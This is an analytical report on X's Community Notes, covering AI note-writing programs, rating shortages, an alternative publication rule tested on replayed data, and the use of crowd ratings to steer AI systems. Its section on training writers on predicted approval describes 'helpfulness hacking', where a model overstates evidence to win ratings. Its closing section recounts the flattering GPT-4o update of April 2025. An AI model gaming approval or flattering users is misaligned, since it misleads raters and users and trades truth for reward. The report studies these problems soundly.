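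AI-written notes already get fewer ratings than human-written ones. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* reports a median of 23 raters for human notes and 12 for AI notes between February and May 2026. Collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and contributors help to revise, had a median of five, half the number a note usually needs. Only 1.8% of them reached helpful status.

The Community Writer's filters and deletions are a response to this shortage. In the example, a program that withheld the weaker half of the 200 drafts would leave enough ratings for the other 100. This works only if the program can predict which notes raters will approve, and AI writers still write unneeded notes more often than people do. Li and Bakker's program sometimes took jokes and opinions literally and corrected them. Raters said no note was needed in 37% of the less favourable ratings of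 its notes, compared with 26% for human notes on the same posts. R Street counted this complaint in 277,282 ratings of AI notes, about one in six of the total.

R Street also estimated that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes that had stalled for lack of ratings would have become helpful if enough people had rated them. This is probably too high, because it assumes that the stalled notes would do as well as the same writers' notes that did get a verdict, and almost nine in ten of those were helpful. Raters may have skipped many of the stalled notes because they were unconvincing or unnecessary. The estimate also doesn't account for the possibility that more ratings would have revealed a split between the two sides.

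### Claims that take effort to check

Raters seem to give less attention to claims that are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* examined 2,250 posts about vaccines, from January 2024 to June 2025, on which contributors had proposed notes. The researchers asked 382 people to judge how hard each claim would be to check, on a scale from one to five, and compared the answers with what had happened to the notes.

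Contributors proposed as many notes on claims that were hard to check as on easy ones. But each additional point of difficulty was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings on a post's leading note, or roughly 25 fewer for the hardest claims than for the easiest. Posts with the easiest claims got a helpful note 9.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for posts with the hardest. Believable claims were also harder to check, and 4.6% of posts that people found both believable and hard to check got a helpful note.

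"Helpful" ratings fell by about five per point of claim difficulty, but "not helpful" ratings did not increase. More disagreement among raters about hard claims should have increased "not helpful" ratings, so this suggests that people skipped the notes instead of rejecting them. However, the study did not observe how much effort anyone made, and there is some evidence that the notes on hard claims were weaker. They cited fewer sources, and raters were more likely to say that they missed key points. The difficulty scores are also rough, because only two people judged each post and they often disagreed.

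AI writers could help with weak sourcing. According to R Street, AI-written notes averaged 2.2 links, compared with 1.4 in human-written notes. But human raters still have to read those links before deciding whether a note is right, so a note with more links may take longer to judge.

Programs may also learn to avoid the same claims. The Community Writer's model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, based on which posts got one before. If raters neglected notes on hard claims, the model could learn to skip such posts, even when they are misleading and the program could write a good note. This is an inference, because Miller and colleagues don't report results by difficulty.

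### Whether notes reach readers sooner

None of these studies measures how AI writers have changed the display delay. Miller and colleagues write that the Community Writer's early drafts lead to helpful status sooner, but their 60% figure describes which draft came first. They also report that its notes made up 52% of helpful notes and received 55% of the views. Earlier display could explain the difference, but so could a preference for popular posts.

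R Street also measured the rest of the wait, from writing to verdict. The median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, a difference small enough to be chance. The monthly median for both fell from about 7.5 hours to about five over the seven months. The last month makes the improvement look larger than it was, because R Street downloaded the data on 23 March, before slow verdicts on March notes had come in. The data also end before AI writers were producing half of all helpful notes, so they can't show whether the large increase in drafts that followed slowed raters down.

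Adding the time to propose a note to the time to rate it gives a rough estimate of how much faster drafting could reduce reposts. If a program proposes a note when a post reaches the XXL feed, at 3.1 hours, and rating takes another six, the note appears after about nine hours. Under the half-life formula used earlier, it would reduce total reposts by about 20%. If the program finds the post only in the Small feed, at 10.1 hours, the note appears after about 16 hours and the reduction would be about 9%. Even a note proposed as soon as the post appeared would wait six hours for ratings and reduce reposts by about 30%.

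The Community Writer's gain is probably closer to the lower end. About 70% of the posts on which it got a helpful note came through the three smaller feeds, where the median post was already nine to ten hours old, about the age at which people typically write the first note. The program may have picked the younger posts in those feeds, so its notes could have come earlier than this suggests.

Researchers could measure the change directly by using X's public data to compare display delays before and after September 2025. They would need to separate posts that people would have noted anyway from posts that got a note only because of AI. If programs add many notes to old posts that human writers had missed, the median delay could rise even as more readers see a correction.

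## A test of publishing notes on fewer ratings

Programs can now draft more notes than contributors have time to rate. Even if ratings stay scarce, X could show notes sooner by requiring fewer ratings per note. Laprevotte tested this by replaying nearly ten months of X's public data under a different publication rule. The replay is the most direct evidence so far on how much publishing sooner would lower the quality of notes.

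### Why a well-liked note still has to wait

To get helpful status in the main scorer, a note needs a score of at least 0.40, and X's program pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte shows that this pull works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings (8.97) that are worth nothing. These imaginary ratings weigh heavily against a handful of real ones and hardly matter among hundreds. For a note with k ratings:

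note score = average adjusted rating × k / (k + 8.97)

An adjusted rating is what remains after subtracting the overall mean, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoints. Setting the score to 0.40 gives the average that a note needs:

required average = 0.40 × (1 + 8.97 / k)

| Ratings | Required average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

Note B, from the first scoring example, had "helpful" ratings from five people in each camp and an adjusted average of 0.8. It scored 0.79 in the simplified calculation, but with the full pull it scores 0.42 and barely passes. If only eight people had rated it, all favourably, it would score 0.38 and need more ratings to pass. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that notes generally need at least ten ratings. A note with a lower but still good average of 0.5 needs 36.

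The pull is there because the first ten raters may be an unusual group, or a small organised one. But it also holds notes back until they get more ratings, which often never come. Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that met all the main scorer's conditions except the score. About a third of them (178,783) had an average above 0.40, so they would eventually pass if new ratings resembled the old ones. Among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% got no ratings from experienced raters after their first day, and 68.8% got none after their third.

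Oddly, a side effect of the formula is that a favourable rating can make a note lose its status. Suppose a note has 50 ratings with an adjusted average of 0.472, which gives it a score of just over 0.400. Another person then rates it "somewhat helpful", worth 0.3 after adjustment. This mildly supportive rating is below the 0.40 the note has to average, so the score drops to 0.399.

### Judging a note by earlier ones

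Laprevotte's alternative, the precedent rule, uses X's estimates of the raters but not X's score for the note. It first compares each rating with the mark that rater usually gives. If someone's usual mark is 0.2, a "helpful" rating counts as 0.8 for the note. If a more generous rater's usual mark is 0.7, a "helpful" rating counts as only 0.3 for the note, and a "somewhat helpful" rating counts as 0.2 against it. A cap limits how much any single rating can contribute.

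Each note then has four totals for each camp: the support, the opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong viewpoints. Laprevotte included the last total because the people who object most to a note often have strong viewpoints, and publishing before any of them have rated it is risky.

The rule publishes a note if it meets four conditions:

1. The note's evidence is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published. It must have no less support, no fewer raters of either kind and no more opposition in either camp than each of those five had when X approved them.
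2. No note that X rated "not helpful" had evidence at least as strong as the new note's.
3. The note's total support is at least 3.0, or about eight typical ratings.
4. The first three conditions still hold after adding one rating of the greatest possible opposition, whichever camp it comes from.

An invented example shows how the first and last conditions work together. To keep it short, it leaves out the numbers of raters.

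| | Support, camp 1 | Support, camp 2 | Opposition, camp 1 | Opposition, camp 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New note | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Published note P | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Published note Q | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The new note is at least as strong as both P and Q. If camp 1 then adds a hostile rating worth 0.8, the opposition there rises to 1.0. That is still below P's 1.1 but above Q's 0.5, so only P counts as a precedent. If fewer than five precedents remain, the note has to wait for more support.

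Note A, with ten supporters from one camp and none from the other, could match only published notes that also had no support from the second camp, even if it gained more supporters from the first. The rule therefore still requires broad agreement, although it never uses the note's own viewpoint. It compares notes by the strength of their ratings and ignores their subject, so a note about vaccines can qualify because of five published notes about football.

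X's program already has a step that resembles the hostile rating. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a paper that introduces a dataset of notes and outlines X's scoring, describes how the program adds invented ratings and recalculates a note's score to find its upper and lower limits. The precedent rule differs in that a rating above the rater's usual mark can never disqualify a note, as long as the precedents and the estimates of raters stay fixed.

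However, X would have to keep adjusting the rule, because each newly published note adds a possible precedent and makes it easier to find five weak ones.

### What the replay found

Laprevotte took the precedents from notes written before 10 November 2025 and tested the rule on the 857,256 notes written from then until 30 August 2026, replaying the ratings in the order they arrived.

| Published by | Notes | Share of "helpful" ratings from randomly sampled raters |
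|---|---|---|
| Both X and the precedent rule | 69,074 | 0.920 |
| Only X | 22,596 | 0.865 |
| Only the precedent rule | 35,945 | 0.858 |
| X in total | 91,670 | 0.908 |

The rule recovered 75.4% of X's helpful decisions. If X kept all its own publications and added the 35,945 other notes the rule would publish, the share of notes that reach the public would rise from 10.7% to 14.9%. The added notes had a median of 50 ratings, close to the median of 57 for X's publications. Some of them may be on posts that already had a visible note, so the number of newly corrected posts is probably smaller.

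The gain in speed was modest for most notes. After Laprevotte added 65 minutes to the rule's times to account for X's processing and hold, the rule published the shared notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. The mean gain was 9.3 hours, because a minority of notes took much longer to appear under X's system. The slowest tenth took at least 35.6 hours under X's system, compared with 18.5 under the rule.

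Under the half-life formula used earlier, showing a note 14.4 hours after its post instead of 15.3 raises the overall reduction in reposts from 9.7% to 10.8%. The gain is larger for slow notes, and showing one after 19 hours instead of 36 raises the reduction from under 1% to about 6%.

### What randomly sampled raters thought

The right-hand column of the table is based on ratings of notes that X showed to contributors at random, and X labels these ratings in its public data. Most contributors instead rate notes on posts they came across in their feeds, so they may already have opinions about the subject. Laprevotte kept the ratings of randomly shown notes out of the rule's calculations and used them to check its results. The column shows "helpful" ratings as a share of "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings combined, for notes with at least three such ratings.

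By this measure, the rule's additions (0.858) are about as good as the notes that only X published (0.865). But those notes were among X's weaker publications and were unusually contested, with a median of 15.0% "not helpful" ratings, compared with 6.7% for all of X's publications. The additions do worse than X's publications as a whole, with about 14% of random ratings unfavourable, compared with 9%.

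The real gap might be smaller, because X's program uses the random ratings when deciding which notes to publish. The notes it published had therefore already passed a test based partly on the data Laprevotte used to grade them, while the notes added by the rule had not. The grades also cover few notes. In one comparison, only 635 of the 11,498 notes added by the rule alone had enough random ratings to be included.

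X could also publish more notes by lowering its threshold. Laprevotte tried this with a copy of the main scorer, and a threshold of 0.31 added about as many notes as the rule did (37,401), but their helpful share was only 0.838. Weakening the scorer's pull towards zero instead gave a share of 0.813. The rule therefore seems to choose better notes than a lower threshold would. However, the copy approved only 59.7% of the notes that X's main scorer had published, and a loosened copy of the newer Gaussian scorer did slightly better than the rule.

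The clearest trade between speed and quality appears when the number of hostile ratings changes.

| Hostile ratings a note must survive | Notes added | Helpful share of additions | Median lead over X | Early approvals that fail the rule by the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 139,019 | 0.827 | 3.3 hours | 29.3% |
| One | 35,945 | 0.858 | 0.9 hours | 22.9% |
| Two | 8,588 | 0.850 | −0.5 hours | 20.5% |

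Dropping the requirement that notes survive one hostile rating would raise the median lead over X from 0.9 to 3.3 hours and add almost four times as many notes, but raters would like those notes less. It would also publish 243 notes that X later rated "not helpful", compared with 37 under the requirement. Requiring notes to survive two hostile ratings makes the rule slower than X without improving quality. The number of precedents required affects quality much less. Requiring two gave a helpful share of 0.851 and a lead of 1.35 hours, while requiring 50 gave 0.862 and almost no lead.

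The last column of the table covers all the notes that the rule approved before X locked their status, including those that X also published. The additions alone were less stable. Those approved before the lock had a helpful share of 0.826, and 34.1% of them no longer met the rule's conditions when the lock came. If X kept checking the additions and took down any that failed, 22,351 would remain, with a helpful share of 0.910, about the same as X's own publications. But readers would see more than a third of the additions appear and then disappear, compared with three in ten displayed notes that lost helpful status in the earlier study of reversals.

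Combined with X's existing scorers, the rule would also make it easier for a coordinated group to get a note published, but harder for such a group to suppress one.

### Why a replay cannot settle the matter

A replay can show very accurately what a different rule would have done with the ratings people gave. In their study of reversals, Chuai and colleagues ran X's published code on the public data and got the same status as X for 99.8% of notes. But nobody knows what ratings people would have given if the notes had appeared at different times.

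This matters most for the 35,945 additions. X never displayed them, so their ratings came from contributors who saw them as proposals. The study of reversals found that ratings jump once a note is displayed, and that opposed raters become more negative. If X had displayed the additions, more than the replay's 34.1% might have failed. Display could also have helped some of them by attracting supporters, since many notes stall because nobody rates them after the first few days.

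X could test this by applying the rule to a random half of the posts with proposed notes, keeping the present system for the other half, and comparing the random ratings and later reversals between the two halves. It would also have to measure the effect on notes that both systems publish, because showing them earlier would change their ratings too.

Even this experiment would measure whether people found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were true. A note can be accurate and still seem unhelpful because it leaves something out. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, as claims got harder to check, raters complained more often that notes missed key points, but not that they were incorrect, badly sourced or biased.

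The notes on hard claims may have been as accurate as the others, or raters may have missed their mistakes, since errors in a note are probably hard to spot when the claim itself is hard to check. A high helpful share is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for early notes on these claims.

Contributors also have a reason to agree with each other. Since September 2022, X has given each of them a score that rises when their rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it does not. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that this scoring may encourage people to rate as they expect the majority to. If it does, their ratings are less independent than they appear, and ten matching ratings are weaker evidence than ten from people with nothing to gain by agreeing.

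To check the accuracy of the notes that the precedent rule would add, experts would have to examine a sample. Medical professionals did this for vaccine notes in the JAMA study and judged 98% to be accurate, but no one has done it for the added notes.

### Getting more from each rating

Another way to need fewer ratings is to give more weight to the informative ones. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number for each rater to the scoring formula:

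predicted rating = overall mean + rater generosity + (sensitivity × note score) + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Sensitivity measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes, after accounting for viewpoint. Everyone starts at 1. Someone who consistently rates good notes helpful and poor ones unhelpful moves above 1, while someone who rates every note helpful moves towards zero. The program gives more weight to raters with higher sensitivity when it calculates a note's score.

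Goyal and colleagues show that favouring raters whose ratings the model predicts well rewards strong partisans, because their ratings are very predictable. Sensitivity avoids this problem by counting only the part of a rating that viewpoint does not explain, and it was only weakly related to how partisan a rater was.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. For a series of two-day periods in October, they estimated the scores of new notes from a limited number of ratings and compared these estimates with the notes' scores two days after each period ended. Their method needed 27% fewer ratings to match the standard formula's accuracy with 20 ratings, and 40% fewer to match its accuracy with 160. If ratings arrived at a steady rate, a 27% reduction would shorten the median time from writing to helpful status, which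 is 6.2 hours, by about an hour and a half.

The real saving may be much smaller. Each method was compared with its own later scores, so one that settles quickly looks accurate even if it settles on the wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own theory suggests a more modest gain. If the program already knew everything except a note's score, treating all raters equally would increase the variance of the estimate by this proportion:

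extra variance = variance of sensitivity / (average sensitivity)²

If half the raters had a sensitivity of 1.5 and half 0.5, the average would be 1 and the variance 0.25, so equal weighting would need 25% more ratings for the same precision. In the real data, four-fifths of raters had an estimated sensitivity between 0.79 and 1.21. The published percentiles imply a variance of roughly 0.04, so equal weighting would need only about 4% more ratings, which leaves most of the measured saving unexplained. This calculation is rough, and the estimates may understate how much raters differ because the program pulls them towards 1.

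Goyal and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew every note's true quality, and found that the benefit of their method depended on how many raters ignored quality. The method reduced the error by 26% when three in ten raters did so, by 13% when one in ten did, and by about 6% when none did. In a separate test, they replaced real people's ratings with random, purely partisan or always favourable ones. When they did this for a thousand raters, the estimated sensitivity of those raters averaged about 0.48. Only about 1% of the real raters scored that low, which suggests that X could expect something closer to the smaller gains.

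Their standard formula is also simpler than X's program. It applies the same penalty to every term, so it lacks the especially strong penalty on note scores that delays notes on X. According to *COMMUNITYNOTES*, X's program also removes raters with poor records and fits the model again without them, so X may already get some of the benefit. The test included only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, and the notes that stall on X usually have far fewer.

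In the same test, a note's earliest ratings gave less accurate scores than a random sample of its ratings, which is a risk for any plan to publish earlier. Goyal and colleagues estimated scores from the first 20 ratings a note received and from 20 drawn at random from all its ratings. With the standard formula, the error was 0.66 for the first 20 and 0.47 for the random 20. It took more than 30 early ratings to match the accuracy of 20 random ones. Early raters are therefore less representative than later ones, so waiting for more ratings makes the sample more representative as well as reducing random error.

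Weighting raters could also strengthen the pressure to conform. If a specialist notices a flaw that most people miss, their ratings will disagree with the consensus, which may lower the specialist's sensitivity. Goyal and colleagues reply that the specialist will regain influence once later ratings confirm the flaw. That depends on other raters learning about the flaw while they are still rating the note, and a system that publishes sooner decides before many of them have.

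## AI systems that learn from contributors' ratings

Contributors' ratings determine which notes appear on X, and X also uses them to shape the programs that write notes. These programs are the closest existing examples of people with opposing viewpoints continuously steering an AI system. However, the ratings affect only how the programs write notes, which is a much narrower job than a general AI assistant's.

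### From training to live ratings

Training is the slowest way that contributors' ratings influence the Community Writer, X's own program for writing notes. X trained one of the program's two language models, CN Grok, on data about what people had previously found helpful. Its prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) is short because, as Miller and colleagues explain, it already learned in training how to research and write notes. The other model, the standard version of Grok, has a prompt that explains in detail what makes a note convincing, concise, objective and well sourced.

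If both models produce a draft that passes the filters, the program submits CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, it may also submit the other model's draft. Those posts would allow a fairly direct comparison between written guidance and training on ratings, but Miller and colleagues report only combined results for the two models.

A filter that checks each draft before submission lets the program use recent ratings sooner. The filter is a language model whose prompt contains the post, the draft, the program's 100 most recent helpful notes and its 100 most recent failures. A failure is a note that raters judged not helpful or that the program deleted because of its ratings. The filter should reject a draft only if the draft repeats a specific pattern in the failures. For example, if raters have just judged several notes correcting obvious jokes not helpful, the filter can reject the next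 draft that corrects one.

Updating the filter requires no retraining, because new outcomes replace old ones in the prompt. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote notes that were rated helpful on about 130 posts a day, so its last 100 successes covered roughly 18 hours. Even with the usual six-hour wait for a verdict, a change in what raters accept could reach the filter within a day.

The fastest feedback comes from live ratings of the program's own notes. The model that decides whether to delete a note was trained on the first 30 ratings of older notes, viewed at up to ten points as they came in, so it can detect early signs of failure. Deleting a note with three or four ratings requires very high confidence, and the requirement is lower from the fifth rating on. A deletion removes only that note, but the note is then added to the recent failures in the filter's prompt and can affect later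 drafts.

### The two-day delay for outside developers

X publishes the status of notes with a 48-hour delay. The Community Writer avoids this delay by drawing its recent examples from its own notes. Other programs can do the same, but few write enough notes for this to work well. For example, the last 100 successes of Li and Bakker's program would have covered about six weeks.

A developer who wants more examples has to use the public data, which are at least two days old. Under the half-life formula used earlier, a post has had more than 99% of its reposts by then. If raters turn against a certain kind of note on Monday, a program that relies on public data could keep submitting such notes on new posts until Wednesday. Its hit rate would fall, and X would then let it submit fewer notes.

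Developers must meet the same requirement to get live ratings as to get the XXL feed, so a new developer has to build up a good record without live ratings. X also prohibits developers from using its interface or content to train a foundation or frontier model, so outsiders cannot freely copy the way X trained CN Grok. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else, but because it writes so many notes, it can get a much fresher sample of ratings there than a small program can.

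### Training a writer on predicted approval

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback, a way to train AI note writers on contributors' ratings. The method adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is commonly used to train chatbots. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

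In the proposal, the reward model would predict how contributors of many different kinds would each rate a draft. A program would combine these predictions into an expected note score. Training would then make the writer more likely to produce drafts with high expected scores.

An invented example shows why the viewpoints matter. Ten simulated raters judge two drafts, and eight of them belong to the same camp. The note scores use the same settings as the earlier scoring examples, with an overall mean of 0.2 and viewpoints of +0.8 and −0.8.

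| Draft | Predicted rating, eight raters in camp 1 | Predicted rating, two raters in camp 2 | Plain average | Expected note score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

A writer trained on the plain average rating would learn to produce the partisan draft, while one trained on the expected note score would learn to produce the neutral draft, the only one above the 0.40 threshold.

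Researchers have already built the kind of predictor such a system needs. *Supernotes* (2024) describes a "simulated jury" trained on 2.1 million public ratings. It predicts how each juror would rate a note on a given post, then combines the predictions into a score. The researchers used historical posts to test whether the jury could pick which of a post's proposed notes had actually scored highest. The results are therefore little evidence of how well it would predict ratings given after opinions have changed.

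Li and colleagues present a research agenda and did not train a writer this way. Three of them also helped build the Community Writer, but it is unclear from the description of CN Grok's training whether it follows the proposal. The proposal's name can also mislead, because *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for training on signals from scientific citations, which do not require agreement between people who usually disagree.

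The most serious risk that Li and colleagues identify is "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that win approval without being accurate. If one draft describes the evidence as incomplete and has an expected score of 0.38, while another overstates the evidence and has an expected score of 0.52, training favours the second, because the reward measures predicted approval and not truth. A more capable model could also assemble convincing sources for a false claim, which would make the error harder for human raters to notice.

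Conversely, an AI writer trained on the fifty unsuccessful notes about the Los Angeles vote rumour could learn that correcting such a rumour earns no reward, even though the corrections were right.

Li and colleagues also expect an AI writer that only maximises its predicted score to settle on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest rewarding unusual styles and approaches as well, and learning from notes written by people. But people may lose interest in writing notes when AI produces most of them, leaving fewer human examples to learn from.

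Their main safeguard is that only humans rate the notes that contributors see. They also suggest having one AI criticise a note and another defend it to help raters. This might expose a misused source, but it would give raters more to read, and the AI critics could make mistakes.

### Drafts that contributors help revise

X launched Collaborative Notes in February 2026. When an experienced contributor requests a note on a post, Grok drafts one, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. Keith Coleman of X called this "a new way to make models smarter", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

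*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026. The data contain 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts (an average of 1.8 per post) and 211,850 pieces of feedback, only about 5% of which included a written suggestion.

The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort the suggestions by purpose, and Grok to assess whether the next version incorporated them. About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim in the draft. Another 21% concerned the programme's policies or whether the post needed a note, which better wording cannot resolve. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing checkable. New versions incorporated 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of suggestions about wording or format, but only 1.2% of personal opinions and value judgements.

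Later versions had higher note scores than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Among 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion and had a score both before and after, adopting a challenge to the draft's claim was associated with an extra gain of 0.085, about a fifth of the 0.40 a note needs. Gains were smaller when suggestions came from people with extreme viewpoints, and larger when they came from people who had rated many collaborative notes.

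Some of the measured improvement may be due to chance. X replaces notes rated "not helpful" more readily than others, and some notes score low because their first few raters happen to be harsh. Those notes would tend to score higher with new raters even if the text stayed the same. Chance also inflates the gap between a note's first version and its best one. If three versions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest-scoring version would still beat the first on average. X could measure the real benefit by giving some unchanged drafts to new raters and comparing their scores with those of revised drafts.

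Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. If the 1.8% counts each version of a note separately, at most about 3% of posts with a collaborative note got a helpful one. However, collaborative notes were mostly on posts where nobody had proposed any other kind of note (76.5% of the posts with one), and these posts may have been harder to correct or less widely seen.

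Collaborative notes that did reach a verdict also took longer than other notes, counting from the first draft. One cause is that X treats each new version as a separate note that has to collect its own ratings, so revising quickly in response to feedback delays agreement on the result. On average, only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. If a draft has eight ratings when Grok revises it, about three of those raters will rate the new version, fewer than the ten ratings a note usually needs.

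The researchers suggest carrying ratings over from one version of a note to the next. Ratings from people who rated both versions would show how opinions had shifted, and X could use that shift to adjust the ratings of people who did not return. This would save time, but the returning raters may not be typical. Raters of collaborative notes are more polarised than people who rate other notes and have given far more ratings, and 83.3% of them have earned the right to write notes.

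These revisions change a note's text but not necessarily the model that wrote it. The study doesn't measure whether Grok's first drafts improved over the three months, as one would expect from Coleman's description.

### When opinions change

An AI note writer can take in recent judgements within hours through its prompt, and more slowly through training. It can miss a change in opinion by either route. For example, raters might approve 80% of notes on some subject before a major event and only 20% after it. If 5% of the notes on that subject in the training data date from after the event, a model that learned the average would still predict that 77% will succeed. The Community Writer's filter would use newer outcomes, but if only 2% of the program's notes concern the subject, about four of its 200 examples would be relevant.

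The filter can block a kind of note that raters have started to reject, but it cannot make the program write a kind they have started to accept. The model that selects posts may also have learned to skip posts on that subject, as it might with claims that are hard to check. If nobody else writes a successful note on a skipped post, later training data will record the post as one that never got a helpful note, which seems to confirm the decision to skip it. Notes by people and other programs can break this cycle, which is a reason to keep a variety of writers. This is an inference from the program's design, and Miller and colleagues did not test for it.

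Research on Weibo, a Chinese social network, gives some indirect evidence that models follow change poorly. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Weibo's Annotations feature, in which users submit corrections but the company reviews them centrally. They asked language models to rate annotations on five measures of quality, such as evidence and objectivity. The models' scores correlated only weakly with human judges' scores, at 0.25 or less.

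Fan and colleagues also used language models to guide simulations of daily activity after five changes to Weibo's rules. The simulations had data from the first 10 or 30 days after each change, but produced smooth curves that missed many later peaks and reversals. For displayed annotations, the forecasts with the smallest average error had a slightly negative correlation with the actual daily movements, so a model can have a small average error and still fail to follow change. These forecasts concern activity on a platform without cross-viewpoint rating, so they don't show how well a model would predict contributors' opinions.

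Recent ratings don't give an AI system the latest facts. DiResta found that many state and local government sites block automated access, so her election bot often couldn't use official statements until a journalist or fact-checker republished them. While a rumour is spreading quickly, a program could accurately predict what kind of note raters will like and still lack the information to write a correct one.

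X's public data could show how quickly the trained models become outdated. These models stayed the same during the four-week pause in updates to the Community Writer in June 2026, while the examples in the filter's prompt kept changing. Miller and colleagues report only totals for those four weeks, but the published code lists the program's accounts, so outsiders could compare the program's success rate in the first and last weeks. They would have to allow for changes in the news, and a month might be too short to reveal a slow decline.

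## Could continuous rating keep the rules for AI assistants current?

The AI note writers on X learn from people with opposing viewpoints, but only how to write better notes. A developer could try the same method on a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Anyone could propose a behaviour rule at any time, other people would rate it, and a bridging algorithm would pick out the rules supported by raters who usually disagree. The developer would then adopt those rules. This input would be rolling, whereas a consultation collects opinions for a while and then closes.

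Suppose an assistant starts praising reckless plans. Someone proposes the rule "Before praising a risky plan, mention the main risks." Raters judge the rule the way Community Notes contributors judge a note. If raters who usually disagree both rate it highly, the developer adds it to the assistant's instructions or trains the next model to follow it.

Part of the appeal of continuous rating is that companies would share the power to set the rules, which they now hold alone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how language models behave. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the broader idea of systems that reward mutual understanding across divides. Its examples are social media feeds, software for large public discussions, and panels of citizens who meet in person.

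Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public about the rules for their AI assistants in 2023 and 2025, but each exercise collected opinions only once. The evidence on how quickly continuous rating would work therefore comes mainly from Community Notes, and any application of it to AI rules is an inference.

### How often the rules change now

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. The company used Polis, a program in which people submit short statements, vote on each other's, and see which people vote alike. Anthropic (2023) reports 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes per person. Participants fell into two opinion groups, although most statements had broad support. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles for training a model.

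OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A language model also ranked the answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Model Spec based on the disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of them. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

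OpenAI described this exercise on 27 August 2025 and included the results in the revised Model Spec of 12 September. Its *Model Release Notes* list three more revisions up to August 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the latest.

| Revision of the Model Spec | Days since the previous one | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | – | Rules for AI agents, new levels of authority, results of the public input |
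| 27 October 2025 | 45 | Mental health and emotional reliance on the assistant |
| 18 December 2025 | 52 | Principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | 243 | Further guidance on teenagers, false premises in questions |
| 29 October 2026 | 72 | Reorganisation around five values, removal of most style rules |

The median gap between revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec is 62 days, although the release notes may leave out small revisions. The latest revision has a new structure, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck.

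Models can take longer to change than the written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind it. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final version.

Sometimes the model changes before the written rules do. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, and 24 days later it expanded the Model Spec's guidance on mental health. In March 2026 it adjusted the tone of another model twice in two weeks. An assistant's behaviour therefore changes more often than the dates in the table suggest.

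### The flattering update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

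Days mattered in this case because so many people were using the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If they all used GPT-4o and spread their visits evenly over the week, at least 54 million people would have used it in any 18 hours.

A new rule would not have prevented the episode, however, because the Model Spec already discouraged flattery. The fault lay in training and testing, and continuous ratings from the public probably contributed to it. The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The people who tried the update before its release also liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable user data and released the update.

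A bridging algorithm might not have caught the problem either, because it discounts approval that comes from only one side and can't detect a weakness that both sides share. Suppose five people from each of two camps rate two answers, with the same settings as in the earlier scoring examples. If everyone gives the flattering answer 0.9 and the candid one 0.7, the algorithm scores the flattering answer 0.69 and the candid one 0.49.

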